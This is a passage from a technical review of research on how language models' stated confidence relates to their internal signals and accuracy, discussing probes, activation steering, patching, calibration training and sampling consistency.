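Miao and Ungar used probes to study why stated confidence differs from accuracy in models without calibration training. In addition to the accuracy probe described earlier, they trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in its target, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%. The cosine between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

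Let w be the accuracy probe's direction and v the confidence probe's. Moving the hidden state a distance t along v changes the accuracy probe's output by t(w·v), which is zero if the directions are perpendicular. Stated confidence could then change along v while the accuracy probe's output stayed the same.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Perpendicular directions can also produce correlated outputs. If one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their outputs will rise and fall together if those two numbers do.

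Miao and Ungar checked for such overlap by extracting ten directions for each signal instead of one. The strongest correlation between combinations of accuracy directions and combinations of confidence directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. Removing all ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The two signals are therefore mostly, but not entirely, separate in this model.

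The angle also depends on the prompt and on how researchers define a direction. When Miao and Ungar replaced probe weights with the difference between average hidden states for high and low values, the cosine reached +0.26 under the prompt that asked only for confidence. It fell to −0.63 under a prompt that asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but that prompt asks for the rating first, and their hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks may alone cause the reversal.

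### Steering stated confidence toward the probe

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects the stated number by adding it to the hidden states while the model stated its confidence, a method called activation steering. They computed the direction from pairs of cases where a model had stated high and low confidence on the same question. Adding more of it raised stated confidence in all three model families, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. A direction computed from maths problems also worked on other subjects, though only weakly in Qwen. On MMLU, it raised average stated confidence from 19% to 76% in Llama and from 64% to 69% in Qwen.

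The high and low ratings came from 11 versions of the prompt, some of which told the model to be extremely uncertain and others to trust its reasoning. The direction may therefore partly encode an instruction to sound confident. It could still control the stated number, but it is less clear that it represents the model's own assessment.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how much to steer. For each question, the probe predicted the model's chance of answering correctly, and a curve fitted on other questions gave the steering strength that would, on average, produce a matching confidence. On maths, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

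They take this as support for their view that models have a readout failure. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain a usable prediction of accuracy and that something else in them controls the stated number. But the researchers created the link between the two by fitting the probe with labelled answers and using its output to set the steering strength. A user could have got much the same information by reading the probe directly. The gain in calibration can't show whether the model failed to use its own assessment or never had one, where an assessment means information that some part of the model treats as confidence.

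### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used activation patching to investigate how models produce the confidence number they state. This method copies hidden states from one run into another to see whether the output changes. According to Miao and Ungar's summary, the study found that models store a confidence signal at positions next to the answer and retrieve it when they later state the number. The stored signal contained more information than the token probabilities did. This suggests that the tokens right after the answer are a good place to look for information that models use when they state their confidence.

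*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) examined where two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, produce the confidence number they state. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one and kept the cases where the model's preference for high numbers fell sharply. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to that preference.

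Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the network's total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and acted at the last token before the number. Within each model, mostly the same components mattered across datasets.

A control experiment on Qwen showed that these components respond to whether an answer is the one the model chose, not to whether it is correct. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered its confidence, measured as its preference for high numbers, by 8.50 on the researchers' scale. A plausible but wrong replacement lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated one, such as "board game" for a person's occupation, by 8.68. Models in Kim and Kang's tests similarly gave extra confidence to their own wrong answers.

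Zhao and colleagues selected confident errors, so the components they found may explain why models state high confidence by default, but not how models tell easy questions from hard ones. Weakening these components lowered Qwen's ECE on questions from Google searches from 0.551 to as little as 0.103, mostly by correcting its overall level of confidence. Qwen answered only about 21% of those questions correctly, so stating 21% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.16, close to the best intervention's 0.159.

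An intervention that varies from answer to answer can do more. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B solve maths problems and then say yes or no to whether it was confident. It said yes 97.5% of the time. They trained a probe on the model's activations over the fixed text between the answer and the yes or no, to distinguish wrong answers with a "yes" from right ones. When the probe flagged an answer as probably wrong, the method adjusted the outputs of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, in later layers.

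This changed 82% of the "yes" ratings on wrong answers to "no", along with 11% of the ratings on right answers. The AUROC of the model's probability of saying yes rose from 0.665 to 0.903, which no rescaling could have achieved. In Gemma3-4B the gain was smaller, from 0.768 to 0.817. So just before the model stated its confidence, it had information that separates right from wrong answers, in a form that later layers could respond to. However, as in Miao and Ungar's experiment, the probe supplied the link between that information and the stated confidence.

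### Probes on unfamiliar material

The usual objection to probes is that they fail when the questions change, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Confidence Before Answering*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to state a confidence before answering, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers among several attempts. They compared this method, called CoCA, with two predictors trained on the same kind of maths data. One was a two-layer probe that read the model's hidden states. The other was a small language model that saw only the question, so it also served as a text-only baseline.

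Both predictors could improve calibration on maths, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. The text-only predictor's outputs clustered around 0.5. CoCA's stated confidence generalised better. Training the 3-billion-parameter model only on maths cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The researchers argue that predictors trained on a fixed set of right and wrong labels tend to learn surface patterns such as problem difficulty.

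If the estimate from a probe trained on maths questions differs from the model's stated confidence on factual questions, the probe may be wrong. The gap is evidence of residual disagreement only if the probe predicts correctness on those same factual questions, and either does so better than stated confidence or improves predictions when combined with it.

A probe can fail on new material even if the hidden states still contain the information. Its weights may no longer fit because the model represents its chance of success differently for code than for maths, or its scores may be on the wrong scale but still rank answers well. Probes can also keep working when the material changes less. The probe for the DCPO model still ranked answers well on problems from newer maths competitions, and the one for EF-8B stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on new sources of news. Both were tested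 within one kind of task, whereas the probe in the CoCA experiments had to transfer from one kind to another.

Researchers can separate these explanations by fitting a new probe on a few hundred labelled examples from the new domain. If only the scale has shifted, recalibrating the old probe's output will be enough. If the new probe works where the old one failed, the hidden states contained the information but the old weights were wrong for extracting it. If both fail, the information may be absent, or a linear probe may be unable to find it with so few examples. The same problem arises when researchers apply a probe from the original model to a calibration-trained version, because training can also change the hidden states.

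## What changes inside the model during calibration training?

A probe fitted to a calibration-trained model can show that the model's hidden states contain information about correctness, but not whether that information was there before training or whether training moved it. To find out, researchers have to take the same measurements before and after training.

### The old probe and the refitted probe

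Researchers give the original and trained models the same questions and answers. They apply the original model's probe to the trained model at the same layer and token, then fit a new probe to the trained model. If the original probe fails, the new one shows whether the information is still there, just as refitting does when a probe fails in a new domain. An added-information test then shows whether the new probe adds anything to the trained model's stated confidence.

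| Old probe on trained model | Refitted probe | Added to stated confidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | No improvement | The information stayed in place, and stated confidence is at least as informative |
| Works | Works | Improvement | The information stayed in place, but stated confidence leaves some of it out |
| Fails | Works | Either | The representation moved, and the last test shows whether a disagreement remains |
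| Fails | Fails | Not applicable | Training destroyed the information, or a linear probe can no longer find it |

If the old probe works and the refitted one doesn't, something went wrong in the fitting, because the new probe could have had the same weights as the old one.

Here too, the old probe may give the wrong probabilities but still rank the answers as it did before. Suppose training adds the same vector d to every hidden state. The sum inside the probe's formula then shifts by w·d on every question. If that shift is 1, an output of 50% becomes 73% and an output of 80% becomes 92%, but the order of the answers stays the same. If training moves the information to a new direction, the ranking gets worse too, and AUROC can fall to 0.5 even though the refitted probe works as well as before. Researchers should therefore report both ECE and AUROC for the old probe.

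Hidden states can also shift for reasons unrelated to calibration. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected their probes again after raising the sampling temperature. The best layer for one of their two models moved from 20 to 24, although the model's weights hadn't changed. Li and colleagues adjusted only the layers after their probe, because changes to earlier layers could have made its scores unreliable. Calibration training usually isn't restricted this way. A good control is a copy of the original model fine-tuned on the same questions with a reward for correctness alone. If the old probe fails just as badly on that copy, calibration training isn't the reason for the failure.

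Researchers can also apply the refitted probe to the original model. If it works there, the direction it reads already carried the information before training.

### Fewer confident errors

Guo and colleagues argue that calibration training sharpens a confidence signal that the model already has. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, using the same reward as RLCR. Their paper is a preprint, and its results come from single runs.

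The fall in ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 probably understates the improvement, because the starting figure appears too low. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training (0.869 minus 0.345). Other evaluations in the paper give ECEs of 0.357 to 0.647 for the original model and 0.036 to 0.133 for the trained one.

On 2,500 questions from five datasets, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A further 31% of the trained model's wrong answers had a stated confidence from 0.5 to 0.7. Most of these were apparently at exactly 0.5, since only 3.5% of wrong answers were above 0.5 in another count.

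High confidence also became more informative after training, which suggests that the model did more than lower every number. On 500 questions that the model answered repeatedly, the average share of correct answers where it stated at least 0.7 confidence rose from 24% to 78%. The correlation between stated confidence and this share rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Rescaling the original model's confidence with a single fitted temperature had much less effect. On a set of 500 questions, it left 69% of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5, compared with 3% after training.

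### Where the original and trained models differ

Guo and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement in three ways. One was the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion, from hidden state to token probabilities, to the hidden states of earlier layers. This roughly shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. They used the lens where the model states its confidence and grouped the possible digits into low, middle and high.

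In the original model, most of the probability ended on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability toward low digits for wrong answers with low stated confidence, and right answers no longer went straight to the maximum. This locates the change in the late layers, but the result is partly circular. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output probabilities, so answers with low stated confidence must favour low digits there. The same problem affects a plot of final-layer hidden states, which became more neatly ordered by stated confidence after training.

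The second method was token-level KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions for the next token differ:

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities the two models give to token x, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If one model gives "0.9" a probability of 0.8 and "0.3" a probability of 0.2, and the other reverses those probabilities, the divergence is 0.83.

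The divergence per token was concentrated on the confidence digit, at 0.83. The label "Confidence:" before it and the typical reasoning token hardly changed. But most of the total divergence was in the reasoning, which has many more tokens. For example, 200 reasoning tokens with a divergence of 0.01 each would add up to 2, more than twice the digit's divergence. Such small changes can lead the model to write different reasoning. The reward acts directly on the stated number, so we would expect a large change at the digit wherever the new number came from.

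The third method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of hidden states in the two models. In its usual linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X is the original model's hidden state for one example, each row of Y is the trained model's, and every column has had its mean subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

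At the confidence digit, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained another model to write a marker word whenever its reasoning became unreliable. That model's weights changed by a similar amount, but its CKA fell steadily in the late layers. They conclude that training for stated confidence mostly reorganized what was already there.

CKA can stay near 1 even if training changes how the hidden states encode confidence, because large sources of variation dominate the score. Suppose 90% of the variation in the hidden states lies along one direction and the other 10% lies along a direction that encodes confidence. If training replaced the confidence part with unrelated numbers of the same size, CKA would still be about 0.99. Rotating all the hidden states would leave CKA at exactly 1, but the old probe could fail completely. CKA therefore can't replace the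 comparison of old and refitted probes. Guo and colleagues fitted a probe only for the marker word, not for stated confidence.

### Did training sharpen an existing signal?

The results fit Guo and colleagues' explanation, but they would also fit a model that had learned to convert topic cues into numbers in its late layers. The original model already represents the topic of a question, so the geometry would barely change. The largest change per token would still be at the digit, and the logit lens would still show low digits becoming the most likely output in the late layers.

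The researchers also offer a mathematical argument. They approximate a training step as multiplying the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. With η = 1, the probability of a wrong answer at 90% confidence, relative to a wrong answer at 30%, falls by about half. Such a step only shifts probability among responses the model could already give. However, a language model gives almost any text some probability, including responses in which the confidence follows the topic, so the argument doesn't rule out that training teaches the model to base its confidence on topic cues.

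The results by dataset provide a partial check on whether the model learned only how hard each dataset is. If it had, its average stated confidence within a dataset would be the same for right and wrong answers. The overall averages in the table can be calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
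| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 70% | 34% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 53% | 29% | 38% |
| MuSiQue | 14% | 39% | 21% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 58% | 43% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 55% | 33% | 48% |

The trained model stated 16 to 36 points more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones from the same dataset, so the dataset alone can't explain its confidence. Its average confidence was also about the same on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions, although it scored 20 points higher on TriviaQA. But it could still use finer cues, such as the type of question. 2WikiMultihopQA, which has the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether two films come from the same country. These answers are easier to guess than a name.

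Another possibility is that the model learned to write down its doubts and base its stated confidence on them. Guo and colleagues had a second language model judge the reasoning behind wrong answers while ignoring the stated number. The share it classed as assertive fell from 95% to 29% on HotpotQA and from 98% to 60% on Natural Questions. A model that has just written "I'm not sure" can state a low number from that text alone, without using a hidden confidence signal, although something must have led it to express doubt in the first place.

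A text-only baseline could help separate these explanations. Researchers would train a classifier to predict the trained model's stated confidence from the words of the question, subtract what the words predict from both the stated confidence and the old probe's output, and check whether the remainders still correlate. In Ghosh and colleagues' fact-recall tests on PopQA, a classifier that saw only the question reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.89 in predicting whether the model's sampled answers would disagree.

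Researchers can also test whether a model's stated confidence depends on its answer by erasing the answer. According to Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, it often doesn't, and this is a major cause of overconfidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes a suitable procedure. It replaces the input representation of each answer token with an average over other trials, which removes the specific answer but keeps the question. It then restores the original hidden state at a single position, such as the line break after the answer, and measures how much of the stated confidence returns. Running this on a model before and after calibration training would show whether the training made its confidence depend more on the answer.

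Confidence that survives the erasure needn't come from topic cues, though, because a model may detect from the question alone that it can't answer correctly. Xi and colleagues' probes mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. Among answers to the same question, the probes' AUROC was only 0.65 and 0.64 for the two models. Stated confidence also came to depend more on the question in Guo and colleagues' model, where its standard deviation across repeated answers to the same question fell from 0.12 to 0.06.

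The most direct way to test whether a trained model's stated confidence depends on the topic or on its own knowledge is to change what it knows without changing the topic. Suppose the model states 20% on questions about minor composers. Researchers could teach it the answers for half of the composers, without any further confidence training. Its stated confidence should rise for those composers if it depends on the model's knowledge, but stay near 20% for all of them if it depends on the topic. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to connect their knowledge to their reports about it, and measured the result with separate prompts for answering and for reporting. The paper's revised abstract reports that the gains extended to newly acquired knowledge, which topic cues can't easily explain. A model could still pass by noticing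 which names had become familiar, so researchers should also mention some of the other composers in the new training text without giving the answers.

### Training a model to state its probe's output

If a probe can read a useful signal that the model doesn't state, researchers can use the probe's output as the training target for stated confidence. *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 preprint, calls this probe-targeted fine-tuning.

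The study tested eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, while the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight. The training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to selected parts of the network. Training didn't change the final step that converts hidden states to token probabilities, so the models couldn't improve just by changing how that step maps hidden states to digits.

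In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. If this percentage is a plain ratio of AUROCs, it is less impressive than it seems, because random confidence, with an AUROC of 0.5, would already recover 60% of a probe's AUROC of 0.84. The AUROCs after training were still well above chance, averaging 0.836 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.801 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.771 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral over six runs each.

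A figure above 100% means that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the probe that supplied its targets. The fine-tuned model may have combined the probe's signal with others, so matching AUROCs don't show that the model reports only that signal. The probe also can't serve as an independent check once the model has trained on its output.

The results were weaker at 70 billion parameters. A two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, reaching an AUROC of 0.797, but only in the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence tokens, so a user who reads only the written number wouldn't benefit.

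The signal also carried over to new datasets, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. The PopQA result is less persuasive than it looks because much can be predicted from the wording of its questions alone. Ghosh and colleagues reached similar AUROCs there with a classifier that saw only the questions, although it was trained on PopQA and predicted disagreement among samples rather than correctness.

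Xi and colleagues used a similar method for reasoning models, also in a preprint. They sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in the text with the output of a probe that reads the hidden state just before the answer. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The probe's output was 66%, so they changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. They then fine-tuned the base model from the same family on the edited responses.

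On new questions from TriviaQA, which supplied the training data, ECE was 0.024 for the fine-tuned model and 0.178 for the original reasoning model. On other factual datasets, the figures were 0.113 and 0.542. Without the relabelling, the fine-tuned model was almost as badly calibrated as the original, so the improvement didn't come from the extra fine-tuning alone.

Xi and colleagues also tried using the share of sampled answers that were correct as the target. This share estimated accuracy better than the probe did, but training on it produced a less well calibrated model. They suggest that a model can learn to state information its hidden states already contain, but has to memorize the rest. This indirectly supports the view that training connects stated confidence to existing signals, but it isn't a clean before-and-after test, because the probe came from the reasoning model and the fine-tuning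 started from the base model.

### Uncertainty from a separate answering pass

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compares a model's stated confidence with its uncertainty when it answers directly. In the paper's Explicit Confidence Task, Llama-3.1-8B states how confident it is about a multiple-choice question. In a separate pass, the model answers the question, and its uncertainty between the options is measured. Because the passes are separate, the model can't copy its stated confidence from an answer it has just written.

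The two measures already agreed better than chance in the pretrained model. Agreement improved after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and again after LoRA fine-tuning. The uncertainty from the answering pass also became easier to recover with a linear readout of the hidden states in which the model reports its confidence. The directions associated with reported confidence aligned with those associated with certainty about the answer. Miao and Ungar found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular in models without calibration training, so the alignment is what we would expect if training had connected the two.

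If training makes stated confidence follow answer uncertainty more closely, the hidden states that produce the stated number must contain more information about that uncertainty. Better recovery of uncertainty from those states therefore doesn't by itself show that training added information beyond the stated number. A stricter test would compare how well the states and the stated number alone predict answer uncertainty. If the states predict it better, some of the information is present when the model reports its confidence but missing from the report.

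The study also used a Delegate Game, in which the model decides whether to answer a question or delegate it. Fine-tuning on these decisions improved the model's stated confidence in the Explicit Confidence Task. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", so the model can't have improved by memorizing which confidence number goes with which kind of question.

The model could, however, have learned which kinds of question to treat as doubtful and used that knowledge in both tasks. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), an earlier study, designed its version of the Delegate Game to discourage this use of surface cues. After it controlled for such cues, the models' answer uncertainty was in most cases more closely related to their delegation decisions than to their self-reported confidence. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit suggests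 another explanation for the transfer. Choosing to answer is a commitment, so training on delegation might change this readiness in both tasks without improving the model's estimate of whether it is right.

The study appears on the website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The listing doesn't show whether it is a main-conference or workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers less strictly.

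### What the interventions add

The probe results, CKA and the agreement between passes are correlational, so they can't show that the model uses the information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes the error signal it studies as "diagnostic, not causal" in its subtitle.

Guo and colleagues found that patching the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while patching random positions in the reasoning had a larger one. They suggest that the model accumulates its uncertainty across the whole reasoning and only expresses it at the digit, but they consider the evidence tentative. The position of the patch could also explain the result. A language model predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous token, so a patch at the digit's own position would come too late to change the digit.

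*Making LLMs Say What They Know* reports a strong effect from patching at the confidence-token position, 91% in one direction and 89% in the other, while 83% of the answers stayed the same. Patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the hidden state at the confidence-token position controls the stated confidence largely separately from the answer.

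The effect also grew almost steadily with layer depth. But a patch at the last layer has to transfer the number, because it replaces everything the model uses to choose its next token, so success in earlier layers is more informative. Even a patch in an earlier layer can't show what the state was based on, because confidence derived from topic cues would pass through the same position. The preprint describes the results only as consistent with a repaired pathway for confidence, and doesn't trace the effect to particular components.

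In the latent metacognition study, intervening on directions in the hidden states changed confidence reports while largely preserving answer accuracy. But as with Miao and Ungar's steering, the directions may partly encode how confident the model sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model's wording is, and that it correlates only moderately with the uncertainty in the meaning of the model's answers.

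Researchers could test whether calibration training created the connection between internal uncertainty and stated confidence by altering that uncertainty in both the original and the trained model. They would first find an activation direction that makes the model less certain between its options, and confirm that it changes the answer probabilities by a similar amount in both. They would then apply it while each model considers the question and measure the change in stated confidence. If stated confidence falls by 2 points in the original model and 15 in the trained one, while random directions of the same size have little effect in either, training has made stated confidence more sensitive to internal uncertainty. A trained model that relied only on topic cues should not show this increase in sensitivity, as long as the intervention leaves its representation of the topic intact.

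## Does trained confidence follow the consistency of the model's answers?

Patching and steering require access to a model's hidden states. To measure sampling consistency, researchers only need to ask the same question many times, so they can test even models available only through a commercial interface. They also don't need an answer key. Pres and colleagues count calibration among the goals that require a model's description of itself to match its behavior, and repeated answers are a direct record of that behavior.

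### Running the test

Researchers record the model's answer and its stated confidence. They then sample more answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and use agreement and entropy to measure how concentrated the answers are. Agreement is the share of samples that match the recorded answer. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If seven of ten samples say "Canberra", two say "Sydney" and one says "Melbourne", agreement with "Canberra" is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.80. If the other three samples each gave a different answer, agreement would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

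Agreement is on the same scale as stated confidence, so researchers can compare their levels as well as their rankings, whereas entropy allows them to compare only rankings. Agreement has to be measured for the answer that the stated confidence describes. If that answer was "Sydney", agreement is 0.2, even though the most common answer has 0.7.

Temperature can change the result even if the model stays the same. For single-token answers, sampling at temperature T gives each option a probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T), where pᵢ is now its probability at T = 1. If the three cities have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model outputs "Canberra" 70% of the time at T = 1, 81% at T = 0.7 and 91% at T = 0.5. A stated confidence of 80% would look too high at T = 1, about right at T = 0.7 and too low at T = 0.5.

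Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two questions gets more consistent answers. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers to one question, and on another it gives 45% to one answer and 11% to each of five others. The top answer is more frequent on the first question at T = 1 (50% against 45%), but on the second at T = 0.5 (77% against 50%).

Researchers usually choose a sampling temperature because it helps predict correctness. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) got its best AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0.7 as a compromise across tasks. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) says that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, but its measure of reasoning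 reliability showed no clear trend across four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. For a test of residual disagreement, it makes sense to report results for at least two temperatures, including 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Small samples add noise, which lowers correlations. They also bias entropy estimates downward because they often miss rare answers. In the example with three cities, the true entropy is 0.80, but five samples give an average estimate of 0.58. Unanimous samples are also weaker evidence of certainty than they seem. A model that gives one answer 55% of the time will give it in all five samples in about one case out of 20. With 15 samples, a model that gives one answer 82% of the time will give it in all 15 about as often.

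The best temperature can also depend on the number of samples. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the best temperature for majority voting fell as the number of samples shrank, although it measured accuracy rather than confidence. The samples should come from separate runs, because when researchers ask for several answers in a single reply, as some do, each answer can depend on the ones before it.

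Grouping answers is simple for multiple-choice questions and harder for free text. One common rule puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "August 4, 1961" implies "1961", but "1961" doesn't imply "August 4, 1961", so this rule separates them. A method that only counts contradictions treats them as agreeing. If calibration training makes a model alternate between full dates and years, measured consistency will fall under the first rule even though the model's knowledge is the same.

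*SIMBA UQ* (2025) scores the similarity of each pair of samples instead of sorting the samples into groups. The score can be, for example, the share of words the two samples have in common, but answers that contradict each other can still share many words. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of their five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

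Yax and colleagues avoided most of these choices by using multiple-choice questions, where one pass through the model gives the exact probability of every option. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and consistency as the entropy-based score introduced at the start.

The experiments used ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and five datasets. Two datasets had the same MMLU-Pro exam questions, one with four answer options and the other with ten. A third had medical exam questions with four options, and the last two had arithmetic questions, one with four options and the other with ten. The test questions covered topics absent from training. For instance, models trained on exam questions about subjects such as law and physics were tested on history, philosophy and computer science. The arithmetic test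 was closer to the training data, since it consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers and the training set included one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

Before training, the researchers asked each model for its percentage chance of answering a question correctly, without letting it answer. They then added LoRA matrices to the model and a linear probe at the end of the network. They trained both to minimize the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy, and repeated the training five times for each model and dataset.

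On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 and improved for every model and dataset. The starting figure may be unusually low because even the instruction-tuned models received the prompt without the chat format they were trained on.

After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence formed a U shape when plotted against accuracy. It was high on questions the model reliably got right, lower in the middle, and often high again on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The correlation with accuracy alone doesn't reveal this systematic error. Confidence also never fell below 25%, the chance level, although accuracy often did. On arithmetic, the same base model's confidence correlated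 more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

To compare all the models, Yax and colleagues calculated the difference in correlation:

Δr = r(confidence, accuracy) − r(confidence, consistency)

A positive Δr means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative Δr means the reverse. For the medical example, Δr is 0.81 − 0.94 = −0.13. Across the ten models, the average was −0.12 on the exam and medical questions and +0.27 on arithmetic. The measure works only if accuracy and consistency differ. If a model rarely repeated a wrong answer, the two correlations would be nearly equal whether its confidence followed accuracy or consistency.

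The researchers suspected that the difference depended on how similar the training and test questions were, so they tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic had an average Δr of +0.23 on arithmetic but −0.14 on exam and medical questions. When models were trained on exam or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency on every dataset, with an average Δr of −0.13.

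They then looked at individual questions. A separate model converted the text of each question into a vector, and they took the average distance from each test question to the 100 most similar training questions. They compared this with

Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

which is positive when confidence is closer to consistency. For a question with an accuracy of 0.02, a consistency of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.75, Δe is 0.73 − 0.15 = 0.58. Over 38,581 test questions, each paired with all five training sets, distance and Δe had a correlation of 0.49. Some of this must come from the contrast between arithmetic and the other subjects, but Yax and colleagues report that Δe rose with distance for every training set.

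On exam and medical questions, confidence followed consistency early in training. Later it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The later improvement therefore seems to come from memorizing which training questions the model gets right.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where the option probabilities are almost ready to read off, so confidence might follow consistency only because those probabilities leak into the probe. When Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe in the middle of the network, the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Δr stayed about the same on exam and medical questions (−0.13) but dropped from +0.27 to +0.02 on arithmetic. Leakage therefore isn't the only reason confidence follows consistency.

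It is less clear why confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic. The researchers think the model learned how often it answers similar questions correctly. The length of the numbers is also an unusually good cue, since the difficulty of arithmetic depends heavily on it. The added matrices might even have learned to do the sums better than the original model, which would make the original model's errors easy to predict.

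The study provides limited evidence about residual disagreement because its trained confidence is a probe's output, not a number the model states. The training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so accuracy and consistency come from the original model and confidence comes from a modified copy. A gap between confidence and either of the other measures is therefore a disagreement between two networks. The results are a good reason to look for the same pattern in models that state their confidence and can still answer questions, but they don't show that it occurs there.

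### Errors the model repeats

If trained confidence closely follows consistency, the model is reporting its own uncertainty, or something very similar, but it will be overconfident in the errors it repeats. If the two disagree, the model may have learned something useful, for example that it often makes the same mistake on drug doses. It may also have picked up a cue that happened to work on the training questions.

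Researchers can separate these cases using questions that a model always answers the same way. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 200 questions and gets 160 of them right. Its consistency is 1 on every question, so that score can't distinguish the 40 errors from the right answers. If stated confidence averages 85% on the right answers and 50% on the wrong ones, it must contain information beyond consistency. Researchers can measure how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers by computing its AUROC on the unanimous questions alone, both on topics close to the training data and on new ones.

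| Stated confidence on unanimous answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Equally high for right and wrong answers | Confidence follows consistency |
| Lower for wrong answers, on familiar and new topics | The model has information about its errors that transfers |
| Lower for wrong answers, on familiar topics only | The model has learned its record on those topics |
| Equally low for right and wrong answers | Confidence follows a cue that doesn't identify these errors |

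The comparison should also hold within each topic, because a model that simply states less confidence on difficult topics will do so on most of its errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. They tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

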